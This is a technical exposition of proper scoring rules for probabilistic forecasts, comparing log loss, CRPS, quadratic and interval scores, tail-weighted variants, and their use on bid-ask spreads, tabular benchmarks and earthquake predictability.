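The higher score came from the misspecified noise, because false uncertainty about the slope made up for the noise missing from the model. The true variance averages about 1.8 over the inputs, but the model's noise variance is only 1. With the exact posterior, uncertainty about the line adds roughly 0.03, so the forecasts are too narrow. An interval of [−0.29, 1.99] corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.58 for the slope. If the intercept is equally uncertain, uncertainty about the line adds 0.68 on average, and the total of 1.68 is close to the true variance.

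The widening was deliberate in this example, but it can also happen with standard software. Deshpande and colleagues also used SWAG, which builds an approximate posterior from the path of an optimiser, to fit a straight line to 500 observations from a curve. Every setting they tried overstated the posterior variance. An analyst who tunes SWAG by held-out log-likelihood may therefore choose a poor approximation.

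Held-out log-likelihood measures how well an approximate posterior predicts new data, not how close it is to the exact posterior. The exact posterior describes which parameter values are plausible given the model, the prior and the data. If the model is wrong, another distribution over the parameters may predict better. Deshpande and colleagues show that this can happen even when the model is correct, because with limited data the exact posterior's predictions needn't be close to the truth.

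To judge an approximation, an analyst has to compare it with the exact posterior or a long run of a reliable sampling method. This may take as much computation as the approximation was meant to save, so it is often practical only on smaller versions of the problem. The rising score in the straight-line example was still useful evidence that the forecasts were too narrow. Letting the noise variance depend on x would correct their width directly, without making the slope look more uncertain than it is.

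## Would another scoring rule for distributions be better?

The log score requires a density and is highly sensitive to extreme outcomes. Forecasters who want to avoid either feature usually choose one of three other proper scores: the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the quadratic score or the interval score. Lower values are better for all three.

### Three alternatives

The CRPS works with cumulative distributions. If Q(t|x) is the predicted probability of an outcome at or below t, then

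CRPS = ∫ (Q(t|x) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt,

where 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if the outcome is at or below t and 0 otherwise. At each threshold t, the squared term is Brier's score for a yes-or-no forecast of whether the outcome will be at or below t. The integral adds these up over all thresholds. An equivalent formula is

CRPS = E|Z − y| − ½ E|Z − Z′|,

where Z and Z′ are independent draws from the forecast. An analyst can therefore score 50 simulated temperatures without first turning them into a density, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe as especially useful in meteorology. The CRPS is in the units of y, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error. A wrong forecast raises its expected value by ∫ (Q − P)² dt, where P is the true cumulative distribution.

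The quadratic score, common in research on conditional density estimation, is

∫ q(t|x)² dt − 2q(y|x).

The quadratic score, ∫ q(t)² dt − 2q(y), where lower is better, requires the whole forecast density q, not only its value at the outcome y. The integral is larger for more concentrated forecasts. Without it, a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on the most likely outcome. If the true density is p, forecasting q instead raises the expected score by ∫ (q − p)² dt. The score is in the reciprocal of y's units, so converting y from metres to centimetres divides it by 100.

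The interval score needs only two quantiles, the ends l and u of a central interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval).

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the interval adds 20 to the score. The score is in the units of y. It is proper but not strictly proper, because any forecast with the right endpoints has zero divergence. A wrong endpoint increases the divergence by 2/α times the area between the true cumulative distribution and the endpoint's intended probability, from the true quantile to the stated one.

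*Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior* (Wadsworth and Niemi, 2025) describes a version of the CRPS that the FluSight contest used in 2022–23 and 2023–24. Teams submitted 23 quantiles per forecast, and the organisers took a weighted average of the scores of several intervals. This average approaches the CRPS as the number of intervals grows, but it does not depend on how a forecaster would spread the probability beyond the outermost quantiles.

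For the three forecasters of the running example, the expected scores are:

| Forecaster | Log loss | CRPS | Quadratic score | Interval score (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: N(X, 1) | 1.419 | 0.564 | −0.282 | 4.13 |
| B: N(0, 2) | 1.766 | 0.798 | −0.199 | 5.83 |
| C: N(X, 0.25) | 2.226 | 0.610 | −0.149 | 6.27 |

A comes first on every score because it issues the true density. C comes last on three of them but is a close second on the CRPS. Overconfidence matters most for wide intervals, and the CRPS also averages over narrow ones. On a 50% interval, for example, C scores 2.70 and B scores 3.60.

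### Near misses and extreme outcomes

Suppose a flu season peaks in week 10. One forecaster gave week 10 a probability of 10% and week 11 the other 90%. Another also gave week 10 10%, but put the other 90% on week 20. Both have a log loss of 2.30 and a quadratic score of 0.62, because neither score depends on the distance between weeks. The CRPS is 0.81 weeks for the first forecaster and 8.1 for the second, which is closer to how a hospital planning its staffing would judge them.

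The scores also differ in how fast they grow as the outcome moves away from the forecast. For a forecast of N(0, 1):

| Outcome | Log loss | CRPS | Quadratic score | Interval score (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.23 | −0.516 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 1.45 | 0.174 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 13.42 | 4.44 | 0.282 | 70.4 |
| 10 | 50.92 | 9.44 | 0.282 | 170.4 |

Log loss grows with the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome here, while the CRPS and the interval score grow in proportion to it. The quadratic score levels off, so an outcome of 10 is no worse than an outcome of 5. One misrecorded value therefore affects an average log loss much more than an average CRPS or quadratic score.

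The drawback of this robustness is that the CRPS barely penalizes a forecast for missing a tail. Suppose 1% of outcomes come from N(0, 100) and the rest from N(0, 1), but a forecaster always issues N(0, 1). The expected log loss is about 0.43 nats higher than for the true density, while the expected CRPS rises only from 0.6329 to 0.6331. Someone who insures against the 1% would therefore learn almost nothing from comparing the two forecasts by CRPS.

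### Scoring only the density at the outcome

The log score ignores distance because it is local, meaning that it depends on the forecast only through the density at the outcome. Shuford and colleagues had already shown that the log score is the only differentiable proper score that is local for three or more discrete outcomes, and in 1979 Bernardo proved the same for continuous outcomes. Multiplying the score by a positive constant or adding a term that depends only on the outcome preserves these properties.

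If a proper score for densities is local, meaning that it depends only on the forecast density at the actual outcome, it must be logarithmic. Suppose the score is s(q(y)), with higher values better, and outcomes follow p. The expected score is ∫ p(y) s(q(y)) dy, and the forecaster can choose any density q with total area 1. At the best choice, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't change the expected score, so p(y) s′(q(y)) has the same value at every y. If the score is proper, q = p is a best choice. Then u × s′(u) must be the same for every density value u, which gives s′(u) = c/u and s(u) = c ln u plus a constant. The argument fails when there are only two possible outcomes, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so Brier's score is then local as well.

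Other scores become possible if "local" also covers the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome. The best known is the Hyvärinen score, for which lower is better:

(ln q)″ + ½ [(ln q)′]²,

where the derivatives are with respect to y. It is strictly proper for smooth densities whose logarithms flatten out far from the centre in a suitable sense, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. Multiplying q by a constant doesn't change it, so analysts can use it for models whose total area is too hard to compute. But it hardly notices how much probability each of two separate peaks receives. In the example of the dam, a forecaster who gave a release of water a 90% chance would score almost the same as one who gave it the correct 50%.

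*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues for locality partly because it seems odd for a score to depend on anything except the probability given to what happened. This argument is persuasive when a forecast serves as evidence about which model is right, but less so in the flu example, where a forecast that is a week off is nearly as useful as an exact one.

### Sums and bets

Log scores also add up along a sequence, whether or not the outcomes are independent, because

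ln q(y₁, y₂) = ln q(y₁) + ln q(y₂|y₁).

Log loss gives the same total whether two days are scored together or separately, provided that the separate forecast for the second day is issued after the first day's outcome. With other scores, the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose it rains on both days. One forecaster gave rain independent chances of 90% and 35%, and another gave 50% for each day, also independently. Under the quadratic score, where lower is better, the daily scores add up to −1.135 for the first forecaster and −1.000 for the second, so the first wins. Scored as a single forecast over the four possible combinations, the first gets −0.183 and the second −0.250, so the second wins. The log loss is 1.155 for the first and 1.386 for the second either way, so the first wins under both methods.

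The same additivity extends MacKay's football bet to a long series of bets, which J. L. Kelly analysed in 1956. Suppose the gambler stakes everything in proportion to q each time, and the bookmaker offers fair odds based on r. Over n rounds, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth rises per round by

growth rate = (1/n) Σ [ln q(yᵢ|xᵢ) − ln r(yᵢ|xᵢ)],

which is the difference between their mean log-likelihoods. Its expected value is KL(p‖r) − KL(p‖q). The gambler does best by betting according to the true probabilities, and makes money in the long run if q is closer to p than r is.

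If B were the bookmaker, A's wealth would grow at 0.347 nats per round, enough to multiply it by 32 in a typical run of ten rounds. C would typically be left with 1% of the original stake. (With continuous outcomes, they would bet on short intervals.)

Waghmare and Ziegel describe a related use in prediction markets, due to Hanson. A participant may replace the market's current forecast with their own, and later receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. These payments add up to the final forecast's score minus the opening forecast's. Under the log score, if the market opens with equal probabilities for ten outcomes, its operator can therefore lose at most ln 10 = 2.30 units, however many people trade.

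Few users of forecasts reinvest everything they have. A shop loses one amount on each unsold item and another on each missed sale, and the stock level that minimizes its expected cost is a quantile of demand. The interval score is the sum of two such costs, and the CRPS averages them over all ratios of the cost of an unsold item to that of a missed sale. When the costs are known, a score built from them is more relevant than growth rates.

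### Different distances from the truth

Under any proper score, no forecast does better on average than the true distribution. But each score has its own divergence, or measure of distance from the truth, so two scores can rank the same two wrong forecasts differently. More data only makes the estimates of these distances more precise, so log loss and CRPS would still rank B and C in opposite orders after a billion outcomes.

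Such reversals cannot happen when both forecasters issue the correct distribution given their information, and one has all the other's information and more. The better-informed forecaster then does at least as well on every proper score. A and B are such a pair, with A the better informed.

Fitting a model that can't match the truth raises the same issue. If a forecaster must use one normal spread for both the quiet and noisy groups in the earlier example, which have standard deviations of 1 and 3, the best spread is 2.24 by log loss, 1.88 by CRPS and 1.59 by the quadratic score. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, note that fitting by CRPS is well known to give narrower forecasts than maximum likelihood when the model is wrong. With a correct model and enough data, every strictly proper score leads to the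 same fit.

### Too wide or too narrow

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, asked whether it costs more to overstate a spread by some factor or to understate it by the same factor. For a normal forecast with the right mean, when the true standard deviation is 1, the excess losses are:

| Score | Half the true spread | Double the true spread |
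|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.807 | 0.318 |
| CRPS | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| Quadratic score | 0.133 | 0.066 |
| Spherical score | 0.056 | 0.056 |

The spherical score divides −q(y) by the square root of ∫ q². Doubling the spread worsens log loss as much as cutting it to 0.62 of its true value does, and worsens CRPS as much as cutting it to 0.32 does.

The ratios for the CRPS and the quadratic score hold for any family of distributions that differ only in scale. Both divergences stay the same if the forecast and the truth are swapped. A forecast twice as wide as the truth therefore has the same divergence as one half as wide, after both distributions in the second case are stretched by a factor of two. This stretching doubles the CRPS divergence and halves the quadratic score's divergence.

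The Kullback–Leibler divergence changes when forecast and truth trade places, so for log loss the answer depends on the family:

- Understating the scale costs more for normal, Laplace, exponential, gamma and Weibull distributions, and so does understating the log-scale of a log-normal. For an exponential distribution, halving the mean adds 0.307 nats and doubling it adds 0.193.
- The two errors cost the same for a Cauchy distribution.
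- Overstating costs more for the scale of an inverse gamma distribution, for the rate of a Poisson distribution, and for the shape parameters of gamma, beta, Pareto and inverse Gaussian distributions. If a count has a true mean of 10, a Poisson forecast with mean 20 adds 3.07 nats and one with mean 5 adds 1.93.

The Pareto case is less of an exception than it looks, since a larger shape parameter means a thinner tail.

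All these scores penalize a forecast located too high as much as one located too low by the same amount, except log loss when the distribution is skewed. In forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, which have a long right tail, shifting the density down increased log loss less than shifting it up by the same amount, because an upward shift leaves low outcomes on the steep left side of the density.

The choice of score changed rankings in real contests. The Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of weekly deaths in each US state, one to four weeks ahead. Buchweitz and colleagues rescored the forecasts from April 2020 to March 2023, and the Hub's combined forecast came first on both log loss and CRPS. Among ten leading forecasters, the four with the widest forecasts ranked on average two places higher by log loss than by CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked on average 1.75 places higher by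 CRPS. One forecaster, OliverWyman-Navigator, was fourth by log loss and eighth by CRPS.

The same pattern appeared among the leading entries in the M5 competition, in which almost 900 teams forecast retail sales. Teams in both contests submitted quantiles, so the log-loss rankings also depend on how the researchers converted those quantiles into densities.

A third test used summer temperature maxima from 30 climate models. Buchweitz and colleagues first corrected each model's mean at every location. Where a model's distribution was too wide, they made it too narrow by the same factor, and the CRPS divergence improved for all 30 models. Where it was too narrow, they made it too wide by the same factor, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence improved for all 30.

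They also argue that a forecaster can gain by hedging when conditions may change. Suppose past outcomes had a standard deviation of 1, and future outcomes are equally likely to have a standard deviation of 2 or ½. The normal forecast with the lowest expected log loss then has a standard deviation of 1.46. This is consistent with propriety, because the forecaster's honest distribution for the next outcome is a mixture of the two possibilities, which is also wider than N(0, 1). The practical advice is to widen a forecast when its spread is uncertain.

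Scale also affects how much each case counts in an average. If the noise and the forecaster's errors both triple, the CRPS divergence triples, the quadratic one falls to a third, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays the same. The CRPS therefore gives most weight to noisy cases and the quadratic score to quiet ones. In the earlier example, P was off by 0.5 in the quiet group and Q was off by 1 in the noisy one. The CRPS ranks P first, as squared error does, while the quadratic score and log loss rank Q first.

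A forecaster can also lower an average CRPS by skipping noisy cases. Only 28 of 71 Covid-19 forecasters submitted full forecasts in at least 60% of the weeks studied. Skipping noisy cases lowers the average log loss too, because a case with three times the noise has an entropy ln 3 higher. Buchweitz and colleagues describe log loss as unaffected by skipped cases, but this is true only of its divergence term.

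### Weighting the tail

Users who care mainly about extremes, such as floods or market crashes, can't simply multiply each log score by a weight w(y) that is large for extreme outcomes, because the resulting score is improper. If outcomes follow p and the forecast is q, the expected score is ∫ w(y) p(y) ln q(y) dy. This is highest when q is proportional to w(y)p(y) instead of p(y), so forecasters gain by overstating the probability of extremes.

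Suppose a forecaster believes the outcome follows N(0, 1), and the score counts only outcomes above 1.645, the top 5%. Reporting N(0, 1) gives an expected weighted score of −0.156. Overstating the standard deviation as 1.5 raises it to −0.115, and putting all the probability above 1.645 raises it further.

Economists still use scores of this type. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar, 2025) weights the log score by 1 − φ(y)/φ(0), where φ is the standard normal density. Under this weight, a forecaster who believes the outcome follows N(0, 1) would expect to gain 0.061 per outcome by stating a standard deviation of 1.5. At all eight forecast horizons for US inflation, the paper's model did better than a restricted version of itself on the weighted log score and worse on the plain log score. The model also did better on a weighted CRPS,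 which is proper, so it may really be better in the tails, but the weighted log score alone couldn't establish that.

Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed two repairs in 2011. For outcomes above a threshold u, and with higher scores better, they are:

- conditional likelihood score = ln [q(y)/(1 − Q(u))] if y > u, and 0 otherwise;
- censored likelihood score = ln q(y) if y > u, and ln Q(u) otherwise.

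The conditional score rescales the part of the density above u to have area 1, which removes the gain from moving probability there. It therefore can't distinguish a forecaster who gives a 1% chance of an outcome above u from one who gives 50%, if their densities have the same shape there. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) describes the censored score as the conditional score plus an ordinary log score for whether the outcome exceeds u. In the example with u = 1.645, the honest forecast has an expected censored score of −0.204, compared with −0.254 for the forecast with a standard deviation of 1.5.

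The censored score works because it treats every outcome up to u as the same event, "not extreme", and then applies the log score. Wu and Griffin used it alongside the log score, CRPS and interval score. They cite a 2026 proof by de Punder and colleagues that this kind of censoring preserves strict propriety. The score therefore identifies the density above u and the total probability up to u, but not how that probability is distributed.

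*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) applies the same principle to medical studies that end before every patient has died. If a patient is still alive when a three-year study ends, the log score is the logarithm of the predicted chance of surviving more than three years. Waghmare and Ziegel report that some adaptations of the CRPS and Brier's score to such data turned out to be improper, while this form of the log-likelihood is proper.

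Weighting the CRPS is simpler. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) defines a threshold-weighted version by putting a weight w(t) inside the integral. The weights are set in advance for each threshold and don't depend on the outcome, so the score is still a sum of Brier scores and still proper. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), which describes software for these scores, recommends the weighted CRPS when a forecast consists of samples, because the likelihood versions would require estimating a density first.

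It isn't clear how much weighting helps in choosing between models. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) reports an argument that, if one of two densities is true, the most powerful test between them uses the plain log score. In simulations where both densities were wrong, weighted scores had no systematic advantage either. Weighting can still help when fitting a model for a particular purpose. Wessel and colleagues found that training with a weighted score could make forecasts of extreme UK wind speeds more reliable, but made forecasts of ordinary speeds somewhat worse.

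No proper score can reliably identify how fast a tail decays. Mixing 0.01% of a Cauchy density into a normal forecast gives it a Cauchy tail but raises the expected log loss by at most 0.0001 nats, and a smaller share raises it even less. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, point out that a fixed threshold doesn't solve this problem. They score only the k largest outcomes, each divided by the (k+1)th largest, and let this threshold rise as the sample grows. For heavy-tailed data, the distribution of these ratios approaches a Pareto distribution, whose single parameter, the tail index, describes the decay. The index with the best log score is the average logarithm of the ratios, the standard Hill estimate.

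## What has the method shown on real data?

A 2019 study of German shares used ten-fold cross-validated log-likelihood as its main measure. Benchmarks from 2026 compare many methods on dozens of data sets. Seismologists use gains in log-likelihood to discuss how predictable earthquakes are.

### Predicting the bid–ask spread

The bid–ask spread is the gap between the lowest price sellers ask for a share and the highest price buyers offer. It is an important measure of market quality, but the data are often not public. In *Modelling bid-ask spread conditional distributions using hierarchical correlation reconstruction*, Duda, Syrek and Gurgul (2019) predicted the spread, divided by the midpoint of the two prices, from data that are easier to obtain. They used daily data from 1999 to 2013 for 22 companies in the DAX, the main German share index, with at least 2,000 days for each company.

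They first replaced every variable by its rank, so that the i-th smallest of n values became (i − 0.5)/n. The transformed spread, u, is then almost uniform on [0, 1], and a forecast that ignores the inputs has density 1 and a log score of 0. Their predictive density is a polynomial:

q(u|x) = 1 + a₁(x) f₁(u) + a₂(x) f₂(u) + … + a₈(x) f₈(u).

The functions fⱼ are orthonormal, meaning the square of each integrates to 1 over [0, 1] and the product of any two different ones integrates to 0. The first two are √3(2u − 1) and √5(6u² − 6u + 1). A positive a₁ moves probability towards large spreads, and a positive a₂ moves it from the middle towards both ends.

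Because the polynomials are orthonormal, multiplying the density by fⱼ(u) and integrating leaves only aⱼ(x). This makes aⱼ(x) the conditional mean of fⱼ(u), which least squares can estimate. Duda and colleagues ran a separate regression for each of the eight polynomials. The inputs to their main model were the closing price, the trading volume, and the day's price range divided by the closing price. Products of polynomials in these inputs gave 53 terms per regression, or 8 × 53 = 424 coefficients per company. Fitting and scoring a model of this size takes about a second on a laptop.

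A polynomial can fall below zero, where it has no logarithm. If a₁ is 0.7 and the other coefficients are zero, the formula gives −0.21 at u = 0. The researchers therefore raised every value below 0.03 to 0.03 and rescaled the curve to have area 1. They did this before scoring the forecast, so the log score remains proper. With this floor, a badly missed day scores about ln 0.03 = −3.5, or slightly less after the rescaling.

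The best score for any company was about 1.2 nats. Its forecasts therefore placed e^1.2 = 3.3 times as much density on the outcomes as a forecast without inputs, as if the forecaster could confine each spread to 30% of the scale. The densities were mostly narrow with a single peak for the most predictable companies, and wide, often with several peaks, for the least predictable.

Changing the random folds changed the scores by about 0.01 nats, so Duda and colleagues reported only two decimal places. The sampling error is probably larger. If a company's daily log score has a standard deviation of 1 nat, its mean over 2,000 independent days has a standard error of 0.022, and correlation between days would raise that.

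Some plausible inputs did not help. Adding the day's return and lowest price worsened the held-out score (one sentence in the paper states the opposite, apparently by mistake). Two standard formulas for estimating spreads from prices and volumes also gave disappointing results as inputs, so the researchers turned to the raw variables. Adding market depth, changes in the midpoint during the day, and the midpoint's volatility did raise the average score. The larger model had 1,230 coefficients.

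The value of an input also depended on the company and on the other inputs. Volume was useful for Fresenius. For the energy company RWE, it was almost useless on its own but noticeably improved forecasts when added to the other two inputs. This is possible because an input can be independent of the outcome and still help to interpret another input. For example, someone who knows a thermometer's error can correct its reading to get the exact temperature, even if the error alone gives no information about the temperature.

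Fitting one model to all 22 companies lowered the scores considerably. For Deutsche Telekom, the shared model scored below zero, worse than no prediction, even on the data used to fit it. The relation between price and spread was positive for some companies and negative for others, and fitting separate models to two groups of companies recovered part of the loss. Someone who has no past spreads for a company and must use a model fitted to other companies should therefore expect much lower scores than the individual models achieved.

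### How close is the score to the entropy?

Duda and colleagues interpret their score as an estimate of minus the conditional entropy. They also describe better and better models as approaching the unknown entropy, which is more accurate. On the uniform scale, the expected score is the mutual information between the inputs and the spread, less the average divergence, so a score of 1.2 suggests that the inputs carry at least about 1.2 nats of information about the spread. If the variables were jointly normal, the inputs would explain at least about 91% of the spread's variance.

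Their experiments show that the divergence is not zero. An extra input can never raise the conditional entropy, yet adding the return and the lowest price lowered the score. For Fresenius, the score rose substantially as the researchers increased the number of polynomials from one to about seven, while the inputs, and so the entropy, stayed the same. They also noticed that many densities rose sharply at the ends of the scale, probably an artefact of using polynomials, and suggested that removing these rises might improve the score.

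Estimating so many coefficients also lowers the score. With 1,800 training days, the r/(2n) rule gives a loss of 0.12 nats for 424 coefficients and 0.34 for 1,230. The rule assumes a correct model fitted by maximum likelihood, so it is only a rough guide for a least-squares fit. Because of all these effects, 1.2 nats underestimates the information in the inputs.

Two features of the design instead make the results look too good. First, the researchers chose the polynomials, the input terms and the extra inputs by the same ten-fold score that they reported, and they set the floor of 0.03 by trial on these data. This probably inflates the score only slightly, because they chose one set of terms for all 22 companies. Suppose each candidate's score for a company has an independent error of 0.02 nats. The average over 22 companies then has an error of 0.004, and the best of 100 equally good candidates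 would look about 0.01 nats too good. Dropping terms for one company at a time, which they tried for Fresenius, is more likely to inflate the score.

The random folds are a more serious concern because they mixed days from 1999 to 2013, so the training data for a held-out day usually included the days just before and after it. The model doesn't use the date, but the closing price can partly stand in for it. Prices move slowly, so days with similar prices often come from the same few months, and a flexible model can learn the typical spread in those months. The link between price and date might also explain why the relation between price and spread changed sign between companies. If spreads changed over the years for other reasons, they would appear to rise with the price of one share and fall with the price of another.

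Duda and colleagues acknowledged that the relationships probably change over time and planned models that adapt. Part of their evidence is that a model shared by Fresenius Medical Care and Henkel scored better for Fresenius than Fresenius's own model did. This evidence is weak because they cross-validated only the individual model. With 2,000 days per company, the r/(2n) rule predicts that this difference in evaluation alone would give the shared model an advantage of about 0.17 nats.

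The cross-validated score is a reasonable estimate for someone who has the spreads for most days in the period and wants to fill in the rest, but it could be far too high for next year's spreads. Fitting the model to the early years and scoring it on the later ones would measure how well it predicts future spreads. Holding out whole companies would measure how well the method works for companies with no available spreads.

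### Pretrained models on 39 data sets

The spread study used log-likelihood to compare versions of a single method, while Izbicki and Rodrigues compared about 20 methods, including three versions of TabPFN and TabICL. These are neural networks pretrained on many tables, most of them artificial. Given the training cases and a new input, the network returns a predictive distribution without further fitting.

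The researchers drew training sets of 50 to 20,000 cases from 39 data sets on subjects such as house prices, robotics and wine. They held out a random 25% of the data for testing and repeated this split five times, or 50 times for the smallest training sets. Repeated splits serve the same purpose as folds, although some cases may appear in several test sets and others in none. The researchers tuned the competing methods within the training data, so the test outcomes did not influence their settings.

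The two versions of TabPFN had the best average ranks by log-likelihood at every sample size. With 1,000 training cases, both averaged about 1.9, where 1 means first place on every data set. TabICL averaged 8.2 with 50 cases and 3.8 with 1,000. With 20,000 cases, Flow-Spline, a neural network trained separately on each data set, averaged 3.9 and overtook TabICL.

Some details of the comparison could affect these ranks. The researchers tuned most of the competing methods by the quadratic score, which may have lowered their log-likelihood. They computed TabPFN's density on a grid that covered the range of the training outcomes plus 5% on each side. With 50 training cases, about 4% of new outcomes fall outside the training range. The log score for any outcome beyond the 5% margin depends on how the software handles a missing density. One version of TabPFN had further training on real tables,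 and any overlap between those tables and the 39 data sets would have given it an unfair advantage. But the two versions performed almost equally well, so overlap is unlikely to explain TabPFN's lead.

TabPFN did less well on calibration, which Izbicki and Rodrigues measured by the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the PIT values and that of a uniform distribution. The average ranks of the TabPFN versions worsened from 4.4 to 4.6 with 50 training cases to 7 to 9 with 5,000 or more. A mixture density network was usually the best calibrated at those larger sizes. The coverage of 90% intervals followed a similar trend.

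A model can lead on log-likelihood while ranking in the middle on calibration, because log loss also depends on how much of the information in the inputs the model uses. TabPFN apparently used more of this information, enough to outweigh its poorer calibration. Recalibration might improve it further, as Izbicki and Rodrigues suggest. With 5,000 cases, an analyst could set aside 1,000 to estimate a two-parameter map, which would add about 0.001 nats to the loss per forecast. Ranks don't show how much recalibration would help. If all the methods are close to calibrated, the difference in calibration between first and eighth place could be negligible.

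Average ranks also don't measure the conditional entropy, so an analyst who wants to bound it needs the log-likelihoods for each data set. The lowest mean log loss that any method achieves on a data set is an upper bound on the conditional entropy, apart from sampling error and a small bias from selecting the best method. This bound is meaningless for data sets with repeated or rounded outcomes.

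A larger experiment with galaxies shows why a score that has stopped improving may still be far from the entropy. Astronomers estimate a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, from its brightness in five colour bands. Izbicki and Rodrigues compared methods for this task using about 500,000 galaxies with known redshifts. TabPFN, limited to 50,000 of them, had a better log-likelihood than any other method did with the full data set. The other methods had therefore not reached the entropy, even with ten times as many galaxies.

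### How rankings change with the score

ScoringBench, the benchmark by Landsgesell and colleagues, covers 101 data sets and uses five-fold cross-validation, with at most 2,400 training cases and 600 test cases per fold. The results from September 2026 include 51 models. The researchers averaged each model's scores over the five folds before ranking the models on each data set, because results from different folds are correlated. They then averaged the ranks over the data sets.

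The table gives average ranks, with the model's place among the 51 in brackets.

| Model | Root mean squared error | CRPS | Interval score (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 8.6 (1st) | 8.7 (1st) | 8.6 (1st) |
| TabPFN v3 | 9.9 (2nd) | 8.7 (2nd) | 10.3 (2nd) |
| RealTabPFN v2.5, fine-tuned on squared error | 14.1 (5th) | 14.8 (14th) | 15.9 (18th) |
| TabICLv2 | 15.9 (13th) | 14.1 (12th) | 12.6 (5th) |
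| TabPFN v2.6 | 18.1 (22nd) | 22.9 (28th) | 22.8 (28th) |
| TabICLv2 with conformal adjustment | 23.2 (30th) | 32.0 (31st) | 33.7 (32nd) |
| Forest diffusion | 35.5 (34th) | 41.4 (41st) | 45.8 (50th) |

The same two models rank highest on all three measures, so the choice of measure matters little for picking the overall winner. It matters more lower in the ranking. TabICLv2 and TabPFN v2.6 are 2.2 ranks apart on squared error and 8.8 apart on CRPS. With 51 models and 101 data sets, the benchmark's significance test requires a difference of about 8.4 ranks, so these two models differ significantly on CRPS but not on squared error.

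The conformal adjustment uses a model's past errors to correct the coverage of its intervals, but here it made TabICLv2 worse on all three measures. Landsgesell and colleagues explain that the adjustment compromised distributions that the developers had already trained to do well on CRPS. This is another case in which a method designed to improve calibration made the forecasts worse overall.

ScoringBench does not include the plain log score among its measures. The closest is the density power divergence with a parameter of 0.01:

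∫ q(t|x)^1.01 dt − 101 × q(y|x)^0.01,

where lower is better. For ordinary densities this is almost log loss plus a constant. Reducing the density at the outcome from 0.4 to 0.04 adds 2.28 to the score, compared with ln 10 = 2.30 for log loss. The two differ for outcomes that a model considered nearly impossible. Reducing the density from 0.4 to zero adds about 100, whereas log loss becomes infinite. A ranking by this measure should therefore be close to a ranking by log-likelihood unless some models give almost no density to outcomes that occur.

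Some of the data sets are records over time, such as atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, for which random folds may test interpolation more than forecasting. The cap on training cases may also favour pretrained models, since other methods gain more from large samples. But the rankings changed little when Landsgesell and colleagues repeated the benchmark with caps of 1,000, 2,000 and 8,000 cases in total.

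Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, fine-tuned RealTabPFN v2.5 on many different scores and found that the version trained on a particular score often wasn't the best on that score. In the September results, the version fine-tuned on the 90% interval score came 17th on that score, while a version fine-tuned on a logarithmic relative of the CRPS came third.

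Fine-tuning on squared error reduced the root mean squared error by about 1% on average. For a normal forecast with a constant spread, that would correspond to a log-likelihood gain of 0.01 nats. On scores of the density, such as the density power divergence, the same fine-tuning brought smaller gains or made the model worse. The researchers suggest that the training score interacts with the length of training, the model's capacity and its other settings, but their experiments don't separate these causes. They recommend tuning the training score like any other setting. Someone who reports log-likelihood would therefore use log-likelihood within the training folds to choose among training scores.

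### Measuring the predictability of earthquakes

Researchers have debated for decades whether earthquakes are predictable, often without defining "predictable". Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, define predictability as the entropy of a completely random process with the same basic properties minus the entropy of the true process. For a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time, the random process is a fair coin, so the predictability is 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131 nats per toss.

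For the timing of earthquakes, the random reference is a Poisson process, in which earthquakes occur at a constant average rate regardless of what came before. The main competitor is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS. Its rate λ(t) is a constant background rate plus a contribution from every past earthquake, which is larger for stronger earthquakes and fades with time. The log-likelihood of a record of earthquakes is

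Σ ln λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt,

where the tᵢ are the times at which they occurred. If λ is the true rate and λ̄ is its long-run average, the expected gain over the Poisson process per unit of time is

E[λ ln(λ/λ̄)].

The integrals cancel in expectation because the expected number of earthquakes is the same under both models. The factor λ appears because more earthquakes occur when the rate is high.

Suppose a region has 0.5 earthquakes a day for 90% of the time and 5.5 a day for the other 10%, so the average is one a day. A forecaster who always knows the current rate scores, on average, 0.55 × ln 5.5 + 0.45 × ln 0.5 = 0.63 nats a day higher than one who knows only the average rate. Almost all practical knowledge of earthquake timing consists of recognising periods when earthquakes are more likely, mainly after other earthquakes.

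Zhuang and Sornette split predictability into three parts:

- the gain of the ETAS model over the random reference;
- the further gain of a new model over ETAS;
- the remaining gap between the new model and the true process.

In the coin example, suppose an existing model puts the chance of heads at 0.4 and a new model puts it at 0.3. The three parts are 0.081, 0.044 and 0.006 nats, which add up to 0.131. With real earthquakes, researchers can estimate the first two parts from log-likelihoods on new data, but not the third, because it depends on the unknown entropy of the true process. The measured gains therefore give a lower bound on predictability, just as a gain over the marginal density gives a lower bound on mutual information.

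The paper's numbers come from the coin and from simulated earthquakes, and it does not give a figure in nats for the predictability of real earthquakes. In one simulation, each earthquake directly triggered 0.81 others on average, so 19% were background earthquakes. Predictability increased when earthquakes triggered more aftershocks, when the aftershocks came closer together, and when large earthquakes triggered a larger share of them.

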